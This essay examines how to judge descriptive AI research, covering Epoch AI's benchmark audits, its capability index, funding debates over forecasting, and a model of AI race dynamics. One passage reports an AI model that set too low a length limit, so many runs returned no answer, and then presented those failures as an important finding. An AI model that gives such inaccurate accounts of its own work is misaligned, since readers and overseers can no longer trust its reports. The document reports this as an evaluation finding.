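| A question about language models and chess (2030) | Forecasting site | 0.00% | Not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was 11, but with so few questions and people, the difference could have been due to chance.

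The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The superforecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.55% average for that question. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Using their average would rank the question below four others for 2030 and lower the ratio from nine to about six. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer because one unusual person in such a small group may represent a real school of thought, but they also warn against putting much weight on the ratings.

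The scores also depend on who gives them. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average and the specialists at about 17%. The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the specialists cared more about whether AI would be aligned. The superforecasters found the question about AI buying things the least informative of the interview questions, but the specialists ranked it second among their questions for 2030. Neither group is typical of AI researchers, since the institute found the specialists through its funders and its own contacts, and most of those it interviewed already thought the risk was high.

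People's stated beliefs are also unstable. Seven of the superforecasters answered another survey in early 2024, and their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. Two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold since July 2023, although the questions whose answers were expected to change their estimates were still unresolved. They may have reacted to other news or thought more about the risk. Changes of this size are a serious problem for researchers trying to measure small shifts.

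The score that McCaslin and colleagues call the "value of information" doesn't include choices, unlike the decision-theory value of the same name. The regulator who initially put the chance of fast AI progress at 60% would have made the same choice whatever a study with 65% accuracy found. Yet by the institute's formula, that study would remove 6.5% of her uncertainty, slightly more than the superforecasters' best question would. A high score is evidence that a question is a crux for somebody, but it doesn't show that the answer would change what anybody does or move their beliefs in the right direction.

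Even so, the method suggests which facts about AI are worth recording. The revenue question scored fairly well with the superforecasters, and an ordinary database of company accounts could help answer it. Some popular questions about what AI can do scored close to zero.

A group could also try it on its own results before publishing them. Epoch could have asked people what they would conclude about, say, the risk of political fraud if 71% of adults could spot an AI-generated image, and what they would conclude if 54% could. If the answers were the same, that would be a good reason to study something else. The full process takes a lot of work, but McCaslin and colleagues think one or two questions per interview would usually be enough.

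### Soundness

Soundness can be measured by counting the errors people find in a dataset or test, and how many of them its owners correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after correcting errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. Epoch AI had said in January that a panel of experts had tested and approved problems for this tier, so expert approval evidently isn't enough to ensure soundness.

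Errors like these also distort comparisons over time. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. When Epoch fixes the answer, the model's score rises even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing an old score on the original problems with a new score on the corrected ones therefore mixes progress in AI with corrections to the test. To separate the two, Epoch has to run older models on the corrected set.

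OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. It has 500 programming tasks, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed a software fault in each. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the audit, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

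The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because it expected trouble there. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. A model that scored well above that would have to be producing the particular solutions that the faulty tests accept, perhaps because it had memorized them.

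OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set, so the replacement for a faulty test needs checking too. OpenAI's audits are useful, but it has an interest in the results because its own models compete on these tests. Epoch, which doesn't sell models, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

The number of corrections made to a database can give the wrong impression of its accuracy. Suppose one database has 100 errors, and its staff check every entry and find and correct 90. Another of the same size has 200 errors, but its staff check only a tenth of the entries and find and correct 20. The second database is less accurate but has far fewer corrections. A better measure is the share of entries in a random sample that are wrong, as judged by someone who didn't make the entries, together with how long the owners take to fix those errors.

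Some scores change even though there was no error to correct. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 an ECI score of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one. Its *FAQ* explains that Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for other models can slightly shift a model's score even when that model's own results haven't changed.

Epoch made a larger change on 4 November 2026, when it moved the ECI to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Publications* gives the reasons as better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that a model with capability C has this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

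expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope measures how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that level.

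A Bayesian model starts with broad assumptions about the unknown values and uses the scores to narrow them. It produces thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have led to the observed scores. Epoch reports each AI model's average capability across these combinations and the range containing the middle 90%.

The benefit is easiest to see with two models that have similar scores. Before the change, Epoch gave o1 a range of 140.9 to 143.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of 142.6 to 147.3. These ranges overlap, so they don't show how likely it is that Gemini is better. With the new method, Epoch can count the combinations in which Gemini scores higher. If Gemini scores higher in 95% of them, Epoch's statistical model implies a 95% chance that Gemini is more capable.

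But these ranges cover only the uncertainty inside the statistical model. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no range. A mistake about either of them shifts or stretches the scale for every other model. The ranges also don't allow for the possibility that one number is a poor summary of what a model can do. As Epoch points out, developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, in which case the ECI will be too high.

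In November 2026, Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee. This result counts against reading a record score as a sign that a model can do a person's job. It doesn't show an error in the index, which only compares models with one another. A group that publishes results like this about its own index is probably more trustworthy than one that never does.

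Readers benefit from corrections only if they can find out about them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists dated changes to its database of AI models. In June 2024, for instance, Epoch redefined the confidence labels on its estimates in terms of 90% ranges. Someone who had downloaded the data earlier could learn from that entry that the same labels now had more precise meanings.

### Reuse

Other people's use of a dataset is evidence that it saves them work or gives them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. "Use" can mean anything from building a model on the data to glancing at a chart, and the weakest kinds are the easiest to count. Epoch AI published these figures for 2025:

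| Figure | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active website users | 987,000 | 4.3 times as many |
| Websites linking to Epoch's | 6,700 | 4 times as many |
| Newsletter subscribers | 10,300 | 2.8 times as many |
| Notable mentions in media and reports | 107 | Twice as many |
| Newsletter issues | 40 | 10 times as many |
| Reports and papers | 14 | 30% fewer |

The number of visitors grew more than twice as fast as the number of notable mentions, so each mention now corresponds to about twice as many visitors. That might be because Epoch wrote more for a general audience, or because far more people were reading about AI. If visits to every website about AI rose fourfold that year, Epoch only kept its share. A comparison with similar sites would be the most useful addition to these figures, but the report doesn't include one.

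A citation is better evidence than a visit, because the writer at least thought the work was worth mentioning. The mentions Epoch lists for 2025 include a note from the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*. But writers often cite a figure to introduce a subject and then make an argument that wouldn't change if the figure were wrong by half.

The evidence is stronger when somebody uses the data in a calculation, as the AI Futures Project did with the ECI, because an evaluator can then change the number and see whether the result changes. Other people can also reuse the method, since the code for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, is published. In that paper, Ho and colleagues used the method to forecast capabilities, estimate how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient, and test whether it could detect a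 sudden acceleration in progress.

Anthropic built its own version for the last of these purposes. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and covered about 300 models. Most of those models came from Epoch's dataset, according to a companion page on Epoch AI. Anthropic fitted one line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

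Anthropic chose to build on the index for a question that matters a great deal to the company, though it could have written its own code. That choice is stronger evidence that the index is useful than another 100,000 visitors would be. Anthropic also relied on its private benchmarks, not just Epoch's data. The two versions share few results that link their scales, so an outsider can't compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's.

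Reuse isn't evidence that the data is right. People also reused OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time because it was convenient and there was nothing better. If several groups put the same faulty number into their models, their forecasts may agree, and a reader could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

### Coverage and speed

A dataset can be accurate and popular while leaving out much of what it claims to describe. Coverage is the share of important AI systems it includes, and speed is how soon they appear. Epoch AI's *Database updates* says staff add entries almost every day, including older models they had missed. Staff usually enter the easily available facts at once but may add an estimate of training compute later. *Database updates* doesn't give an overall coverage rate or a typical delay.

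Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of important systems to compare with. Ecologists who count animals have the same problem, and their solution would work here. Suppose a database has 80 models of a certain kind. A reviewer who hasn't seen it compiles a separate list of 50 from news reports and company websites, and 40 of those are in the database. That suggests the database covers about 80% of such models, so there are about 100 in all and it is missing about 20.

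The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. But both lists will probably favour famous companies and models announced in English, so true coverage will be lower than 80%. A reviewer who reads Chinese company announcements would test coverage better than a second reader of American technology news.

The share also depends on what counts as important. For 2026, Epoch planned to concentrate on the leading models and pay less attention to the rest, so its coverage of all AI models might fall while its coverage of the models most readers ask about improves. A single percentage would hide this, so Epoch would need to report the two groups separately.

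Rules that make measurement more accurate can also reduce coverage. In June 2026, the ECI required at least four benchmark scores for each model. Under the November rules, at least four of a model's scores have to lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end don't measure a model's capability precisely. This makes the index more reliable, but an excellent new model that scores above 90% on nearly every test wouldn't qualify until someone ran it on harder ones. The index could therefore omit some of the models readers most want to know about.

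Speed matters because figures about AI go out of date quickly. If Epoch takes six months to estimate a model's compute, the compute used in the largest training runs will have more than doubled by the time it finishes. But a quick estimate is more likely to need correcting.

The average delay can mislead if it leaves out unfinished entries. Suppose companies release ten models, and a group estimates the compute of six within ten days but still hasn't estimated the other four after a year. The average delay for the completed estimates is at most ten days. Reporting how many estimates were complete after 30 and 180 days would show that four were still missing.

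High coverage is evidence that conclusions about the whole field don't depend on which systems were easy to find. It doesn't measure whether the group recorded the right facts about each system. A database could list the name and release date of every AI model ever made and still not help someone who wants to know what the models can do.

### Which results would count as failure

Groups often report totals, such as their number of entries, citations or corrected errors. These totals almost never fall, so they can't show a funder that a project has stopped being worthwhile. Each measure has a version that could reveal a problem.

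| Measure | Total that almost only rises | Result that would suggest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Forecasts that came true | Forecasts published in advance do no better than a simple rule |
| Movement of belief | Readers who say they learned something | People's answers to a larger question would be the same whatever the finding |
| Soundness | Errors corrected | A random sample contains as many serious errors as it did a year ago |
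| Reuse | Citations | Nobody's results change when an evaluator changes the number |
| Coverage and speed | Entries | The share of an independent list falls, or estimates arrive later |

These results will guide funding only if the group and its funder agree beforehand on how they would respond to them. Otherwise the group can explain any bad result, often reasonably. The two might agree that the group will stop making a certain kind of estimate if fewer than half are ready within six months, since readers would then be better off with rough figures from elsewhere.

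Inaccurate forecasts are the hardest failure for a funder to act on. If a trend breaks, forecasts based on it will fail, but the break may be the most important finding the group publishes that year. A funder should worry more if the forecasts fail while the trend continues, because that suggests a problem with the data or the analysis.

Soundness and coverage can show that a group is doing its job badly, but good results on them don't show that the job is worth doing. An accurate and complete record of data centre roof colours would pass both. Reuse and movement of belief test whether anyone would miss the work, so a project that measures current AI and does badly on these two for several years has probably failed, however careful it is.

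Judging a baseline by whether anyone has used it yet would be unfair, because it may go unused for decades before somebody needs it. A funder can still check whether the baseline is sound and what it covers, but those checks can't rule out that someone will eventually want it.

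## Whether the money and effort would do more elsewhere

An accurate, widely read measurement project is still a poor use of money if the same money would have done more good elsewhere. In 2026, people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, argued about whether this was true of forecasting research. Much of that argument also applies to descriptive research on AI, partly because Coefficient Giving has funded both.

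### The dispute over forecasting grants

The critic who started the dispute was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and had won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where they bet real money. The critic would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, but wants the movement to stop funding it. The critic estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, tournaments, software and research, and says nobody can show that any of it led to a better decision.

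The critic thinks forecasting work began with a tool instead of a problem. Forecasters ask how forecasting could improve decisions, much as blockchain enthusiasts look for uses for a blockchain. Most of the money went to platforms and software, but the critic would expect funders to spend it on teams working on important questions if the answers were valuable.

Forecasting also feels useful because it is a game in which people get to be right when others are wrong. Someone who moves a market on AI from 57% to 53% can easily believe that she has improved the world's knowledge. Funders may call the grants speculative bets, most of which fail while a few succeed hugely. The critic accepts this argument for the early grants, but thinks it also obliges funders to stop when a bet hasn't succeeded. Other causes have results to show. For example, the critic credits one malaria charity with saving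 about 200,000 lives.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that he shared many of these concerns, and that the impact of forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes. But he said much of the institute's influence is confidential. It has worked with AI companies on their safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, and it shows its funders the details so they can judge them. The evidence it can share publicly is mostly citations and the part its tournament played in a funder's call for better AI benchmarks.

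He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and with groups that measure things for everyone's benefit, such as Epoch and Our World in Data, whose influence is just as hard to trace. This comparison doesn't help much, because all these groups could be poor value. He also said that most evaluations of such groups had disappointed him.

Others objected that claimed influence isn't the same as benefit. One commenter thought AI companies' safety policies were so poor, or so often ignored, that helping with them was no achievement. The median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament had given AI only about a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, so superforecasters' advice might have made the policies weaker. The chief executive answered that the work concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists mostly agree. That addresses the objection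 about extinction forecasts, but agreement between the two groups doesn't show that any policy improved.

Another commenter noticed that nearly all the examples in the reply concerned AI, and concluded that funders should weigh forecasting research against everything else they could do about AI safety. The chief executive broadly agreed. Funders should likewise compare a database of AI models with safety research and policy work as well as with other databases.

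### The argument from a small share

The chief executive also argued that governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out which views about AI are right. Suppose a funder moves part of its AI budget from ordinary grants to measurement, and measurement is useful only because it improves the remaining grants. The table shows how much better those grants must be for the funder to break even.

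| Share moved to measurement | Improvement needed if it can affect every remaining grant | Improvement needed if it can affect a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 56% |

This assumes that the grants the funder gives up are as good as the ones it keeps. If the funder cuts its weakest grants first, measurement needs to produce less benefit to offset the loss.

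At 1% of the budget, the requirement is fairly low, which supports the chief executive's argument. But a project that changes no grants is a waste whatever its share, and 20 groups that each ask for 1% are together asking for a fifth of the budget.

Epoch AI's budget should be compared with what other charities could have done with the money, since it would otherwise have gone to them. If one of those charities could save a life for $5,000, say, Epoch's $5 million budget for 2025 would have saved 1,000 people. The same budget would have covered a little over an hour of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that comparison doesn't show whether the money would have done more elsewhere.

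A researcher involved with a platform for predicting social science results suggested estimating the benefit of forecasts from the budgets they affect. She could think of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year, although she expected most interested organisations to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. The critic distrusted any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a huge number. The researcher answered that her percentage was the share of spending controlled by teams that use forecasts, which an organisation can look up.

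Her method is better than a guess, but it can produce a low estimate. If forecasts informed 1% of the $100 billion and made that part 0.1% more effective, the gain would be worth $1 million a year, far less than the movement has been spending.

### How far the dispute carries over to description

The complaint about starting from a tool applies to descriptive research too, since Sevilla and Villalobos set out to fill a gap in the record, not to solve a problem somebody had brought them. But a record can be used in more ways than a forecast. A forecast of the best test score in 2025 is of little use after 2025, except as evidence about the forecaster, while people can still use the score itself to answer questions nobody had thought of when the test was run. A few years without a known use therefore count less against a record than against a forecast, especially if nobody could rebuild the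 record later.

The case for charitable funding is also stronger for description than for forecasting. Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have each raised billions of dollars from investors, so the critic can reasonably say that forecasting platforms don't need donations. A free public table is much harder to make money from, which is a reason for charities to pay for one if people need it, but isn't evidence that they do.

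The danger of feeling useful without being useful is probably just as great. A reader can follow every new ECI score and feel well informed without ever doing anything differently. The people who compile the data can enjoy watching the number of entries grow every week, whether or not anyone needs them.

The demand for results also applies here. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch since 2022 come to about half of what the critic thinks the movement has spent on forecasting, and none of the users whose answers Epoch published described a decision that its work had changed. Almost half of the grant money arrived in October 2026, so Epoch has had little time to show results from it, but the earlier grants are old enough to review.

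Some of the most important known uses of Epoch's data are in forecasts, such as Coefficient Giving's analysis of AI timelines. If better forecasts don't improve decisions, those uses are worth much less than they seem.

### Do people already know enough about AI timelines?

Some people object more narrowly that further research on when advanced AI will arrive is a waste because people already know enough to act. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced models, argued in 2025 that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years. In her view, a good plan works for a wide range of arrival dates, and a plan that changes with every new model is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

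She had seen people drop projects that might do the most good around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, although AI had a good chance of arriving later, and work done before the median date would have been useful anyway.

Her reasoning is sound for her own organisation, which would ask for a pause whether advanced AI was three years away or fifteen. Data on timing is worth nothing to it, just as a study is worth nothing to a regulator who would choose the strict rule whatever the result. But some people's plans do depend on when advanced AI arrives.

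A commenter who disagreed with her listed several choices that depend on timing. If the most important decisions about AI come before 2029, the current US administration will make them, and campaigners have to work with it. Timing also affects whether a student should spend years on a degree, whether a philanthropist should spend now or save, and whether safety research on today's models will apply to the models that matter most. If the decisions are many years away, the people who make them may have forgotten what campaigners told them in 2025, so training new researchers could be more useful than publicity.

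The commenter added that most of the people who could take important actions don't yet expect AI to change much soon, and that empirical work had already persuaded some of them, including people in governments. The leader of PauseAI US thought forecasts were a poor way to persuade anyone, because they frighten people and lead them to quibble about dates. Neither had systematic evidence about what persuades officials. A record of what models can already do might at least avoid the quibbling, since it doesn't predict any dates.

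An older version of the objection, limited to alignment research, was that timelines hardly affect what researchers should do. Even a plan as drastic as buying up all the AI chips would depend on timelines only in the short term. Prices would rise within months, manufacturers would produce more within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. The plan might make sense if advanced AI were less than five years away, but whether it was 30 or 100 years away would make no difference.

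Others replied that people who work on policy use timelines to set priorities, even if alignment researchers don't. The argument has also weakened because forecasters now disagree about whether the most important developments are two years away or more than twenty, and even under the argument, timing matters at the short end of that range.

The sudden reversal of opinion over the past year, described in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), also makes it hard to believe that the question was settled. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

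METR then investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% that year. The article's author was less surprised, because AI companies had been reporting much the same thing.

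METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, and the result depended on it. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. The acceleration became clear only when the analysis included models that Anthropic had been using internally. A funder who cares about timing may therefore get more from paying for this kind of access than for another table of public scores.

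### Dating the decisions

Research on timing usually estimates when AI will gain a capability, such as the ability to automate AI research. *Timelines to what?* instead proposes estimating when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out, and how much difference someone's work could make in each period.

The example is a person who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and have no effect after that. If she simply assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven years of ordinary work achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

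The proposal replaces this single date with Greenblatt's rough estimates of how the important decisions are spread over time. It then gives extra weight to early work, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians will matter if AI arrives soon.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
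| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Her work after 2036 has the same effect either way, so only the first three periods affect the comparison. Before the weighting, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45) and starting work immediately scores 60. After the weighting, the degree scores about 60 (1.4 × 43) and starting immediately scores 87, so she should skip the degree.

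The weights come from a small internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and according to the proposal they may be totally wrong. Their accuracy matters because starting immediately is the better choice if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the next two periods. If the weight of 3 is right, new evidence about timing would reverse the choice only if it moved most of the early decisions to after 2036, cutting the share before 2029 from 15% to below 6%.

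A more precise growth rate for training compute is unlikely to do that. She would learn more from finding out how many people already work on AI policy, how much money they have, and when the relevant laws come up for review. Descriptive research can answer these questions too, but a group that tracks chips and test scores would need to collect different data.

### Why decision makers don't use forecasts

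People often ignore forecasts even when timing matters to them. The executive director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for governments and companies, was previously a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of questions that no official asked. Developers of AI forecasting tools also told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

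Officials also check every document before it reaches a minister, and they are likely to send back a forecast given as a bare percentage because they consider it too technical. One person who worked with ministers said some of them couldn't read a graph properly. When he asked dozens of policy officials about large forecasting reports, most laughed and said they didn't have time to read them.

He thinks small gains in accuracy hardly matter to these officials. Probabilities are useful because they reveal disagreement, for example when two people who both say "likely" turn out to be 40 percentage points apart. He has an interest in this argument, since his organisation sells training and he had struggled to fund it while donors gave tens of millions of dollars to platforms and research.

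Another practitioner, who advises decision makers about the future, blames the form of the questions. A forecast gives the chance that something will happen, but the person deciding wants to know what to do. For example, a large shareholder in a company that is up for sale cares less about which bidder will win than about how each result would affect its investments. Scoring forecasts can also embarrass powerful people. In this practitioner's experience, people are more likely to act on an explanation of how a situation works, especially one they helped build.

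These accounts come from people's careers, not a systematic count, but they agree with the experiments on cities, where better evidence often failed to change what officials did. Some of the obstacles are smaller for descriptive research. Officials can use a table of past compute without admitting a bad prediction, and a good account of the current situation may help them work out which risks deserve attention.

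A busy official has no more time for a database than for a forecast, and a table of training compute gives her even less guidance on what to do. The next grant might therefore do more good if it paid for someone who knows what an office has to decide next month and can answer its questions from existing data. A funder could try this with a few offices for a year and compare how many decisions changed there with how many changed in similar offices that only received the published reports.

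### What the work costs and how much of it AI can do

Epoch AI published over a hundred outputs in 2025 and spent $5 million, so the average output cost at most about $50,000. That average combines short charts with databases that staff have to update all year, so it is a poor guide to the cost of one more chart. Skilled staff are a large part of the expense. Epoch AI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Evaluations* lists pay of $115,000 to $200,000 a year.

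This work might become much cheaper if AI could do it. To test this, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in October 2026, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which one researcher tried to hand over his own tasks and the models failed all of them.

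The models did better this time, but not well enough to replace anyone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models also fell short in November.

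Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in a public record. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the final chart could not tell that the finding came from a bad setting.

The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

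Suppose a report takes 40 hours of staff time, with 16 spent on coding and charts and 24 on planning, judgement and writing. If AI does the coding and charts and a person spends four hours checking them, the report takes 28 hours, a saving of 30%. Even if they needed no checking, the saving would be only 40%. Larger savings will require models that a group can trust with planning, judgement and writing.

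Using AI also costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Epoch's advertised salary is roughly $500 to $870 per working day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price, and Epoch doesn't need to use agents so heavily, but a group that used them that much could easily spend more on AI than on the person using it.

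Funders should expect more data for the same money, but they should still expect organisations to need staff. They should pay less for anything readers could produce from public sources with their own AI models, and more for careful checking and hard-to-get information.

Cheaper collection also weakens the case for starting some records early. If AI can go through thousands of old papers in a day, rebuilding a record from them later costs less, and a funder can more safely wait until somebody needs it. But some information is lost if nobody records it at the time, such as what people think of AI this year, so money for early collection should go to that first.

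### Rules for funding and stopping

A funder who can't tell whether descriptive research is worth its cost can still limit the possible loss. One way is to cap the total share of the budget that goes to measurement, because each group can look cheap on its own. If the cap is 2% and a fifth of the other grants are open to influence, those grants would have to become about 10% better for the funder to break even. Good data could plausibly improve them that much, but a much higher cap would be hard to justify without evidence that the data changes grants.

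The funder should also set a review date and decide in advance what would count as failure. Choosing a good sign of failure is harder than it sounds. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme is useful, and will renew the grant only if that chance is at least 15% after three years. It plans to look for a documented case of the work changing a decision, which 5% of useless programmes would also produce.

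If 60% of useful programmes could show such a decision within three years, the chance that this one is useful falls to about 10% when none is found, and the funder should stop funding it. If only 20% could, the chance falls only to 17%, and the funder should renew.

Much of the dispute over forecasting depends on that percentage. The critic expects useful work to leave visible results after so much spending, while the institute's chief executive thinks confidentiality hides many of them. But that explanation is much less convincing to funders who can see the private case studies than to the public. A funder who still expects few documented decisions should judge the programme by another sign that a useful one would almost always show, such as users changing their plans when they see a new figure.

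A baseline, such as a survey of public attitudes, may be worthless if it stops after three years, so the funder should commit to a longer period at a low annual cost and use early reviews only to check the methods and data.

A funder can also check whether users will pay for the research. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, paid for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which explored why researchers' predictions differ and how to evaluate the relevant capabilities. A client like this has its own reasons for wanting the answer and could have spent the money on something else.

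Paid work should probably remain a minority of what such a group does. Clients pay for what benefits them, so a group that lived on their fees would drift towards questions that interest investors and large companies, and might have to keep the answers private. But if a group offers its time at cost for several years and no agency, company or charity wants any of it, the funder has good reason to doubt that the group's subject is important to people with decisions to make.

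When a funder stops funding a project, it should pay for a few final months of work so that the staff can document the data and deposit it in a public archive. This costs little compared with running the project, and it lets someone else continue the series if a use for it appears.

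## When published measurements do harm

Besides costing money, a measurement can leave people worse off than if nobody had made it. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideally rational person who gets free information and decides alone, but not for a group whose members trade or compete.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who own claims to next year's corn. Each will receive 200 units if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. If one person secretly learns that it will be good, she can sell her bad-weather claims, which only she knows are worthless, and buy enough good-weather claims to raise her harvest from 200 units to 333. Her gain comes entirely at her neighbours' expense. If everyone learned the news at once, nobody would buy the worthless claims and each person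 would still get 200 units, so the community would gain nothing from the news.

Public news can even hurt people whose prospects differ, by stopping them from sharing risk. In an invented example, one farmer will harvest 100 units in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and her neighbour will do the opposite. If both kinds of year are equally likely, they can agree to split the combined harvest and have 50 units each. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer still averages 50 units, but now has an even chance of getting nothing. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people in this position would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they had made their agreement.

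This result changes if people can act on the news in other ways. When Hirshleifer let his community choose what to invest in, public information helped, because everyone could invest in what would pay off. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later working paper, combines the two effects and finds that public information can be undesirable even if it is free and precise.

Translators, for instance, might want insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If a new dataset shows that AI will replace them soon, no insurer will cover them cheaply, but they can start retraining earlier. People probably use AI data more often for decisions like retraining than for insurance, so this harm is likely to be small.

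Hirshleifer also explained why people may pay too much for public information. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost. AI companies could pay for a public test for the same reason if each believes its own model is the best. A client's willingness to pay for research is therefore better evidence that the client wants it than that it benefits society.

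### Knowing how close the rivals are

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a more dangerous situation, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

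A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know (and can't exceed 1):

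- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose μ/2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses Δ/e. This is just low enough that the other team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake.

These are the resulting chances of disaster for some example values.

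| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. They also note the exception in the third row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low and teams are safer if they can see each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. In all four rows, risk increases most when teams learn their own capabilities, which they could do by private testing, without anyone publishing anything.

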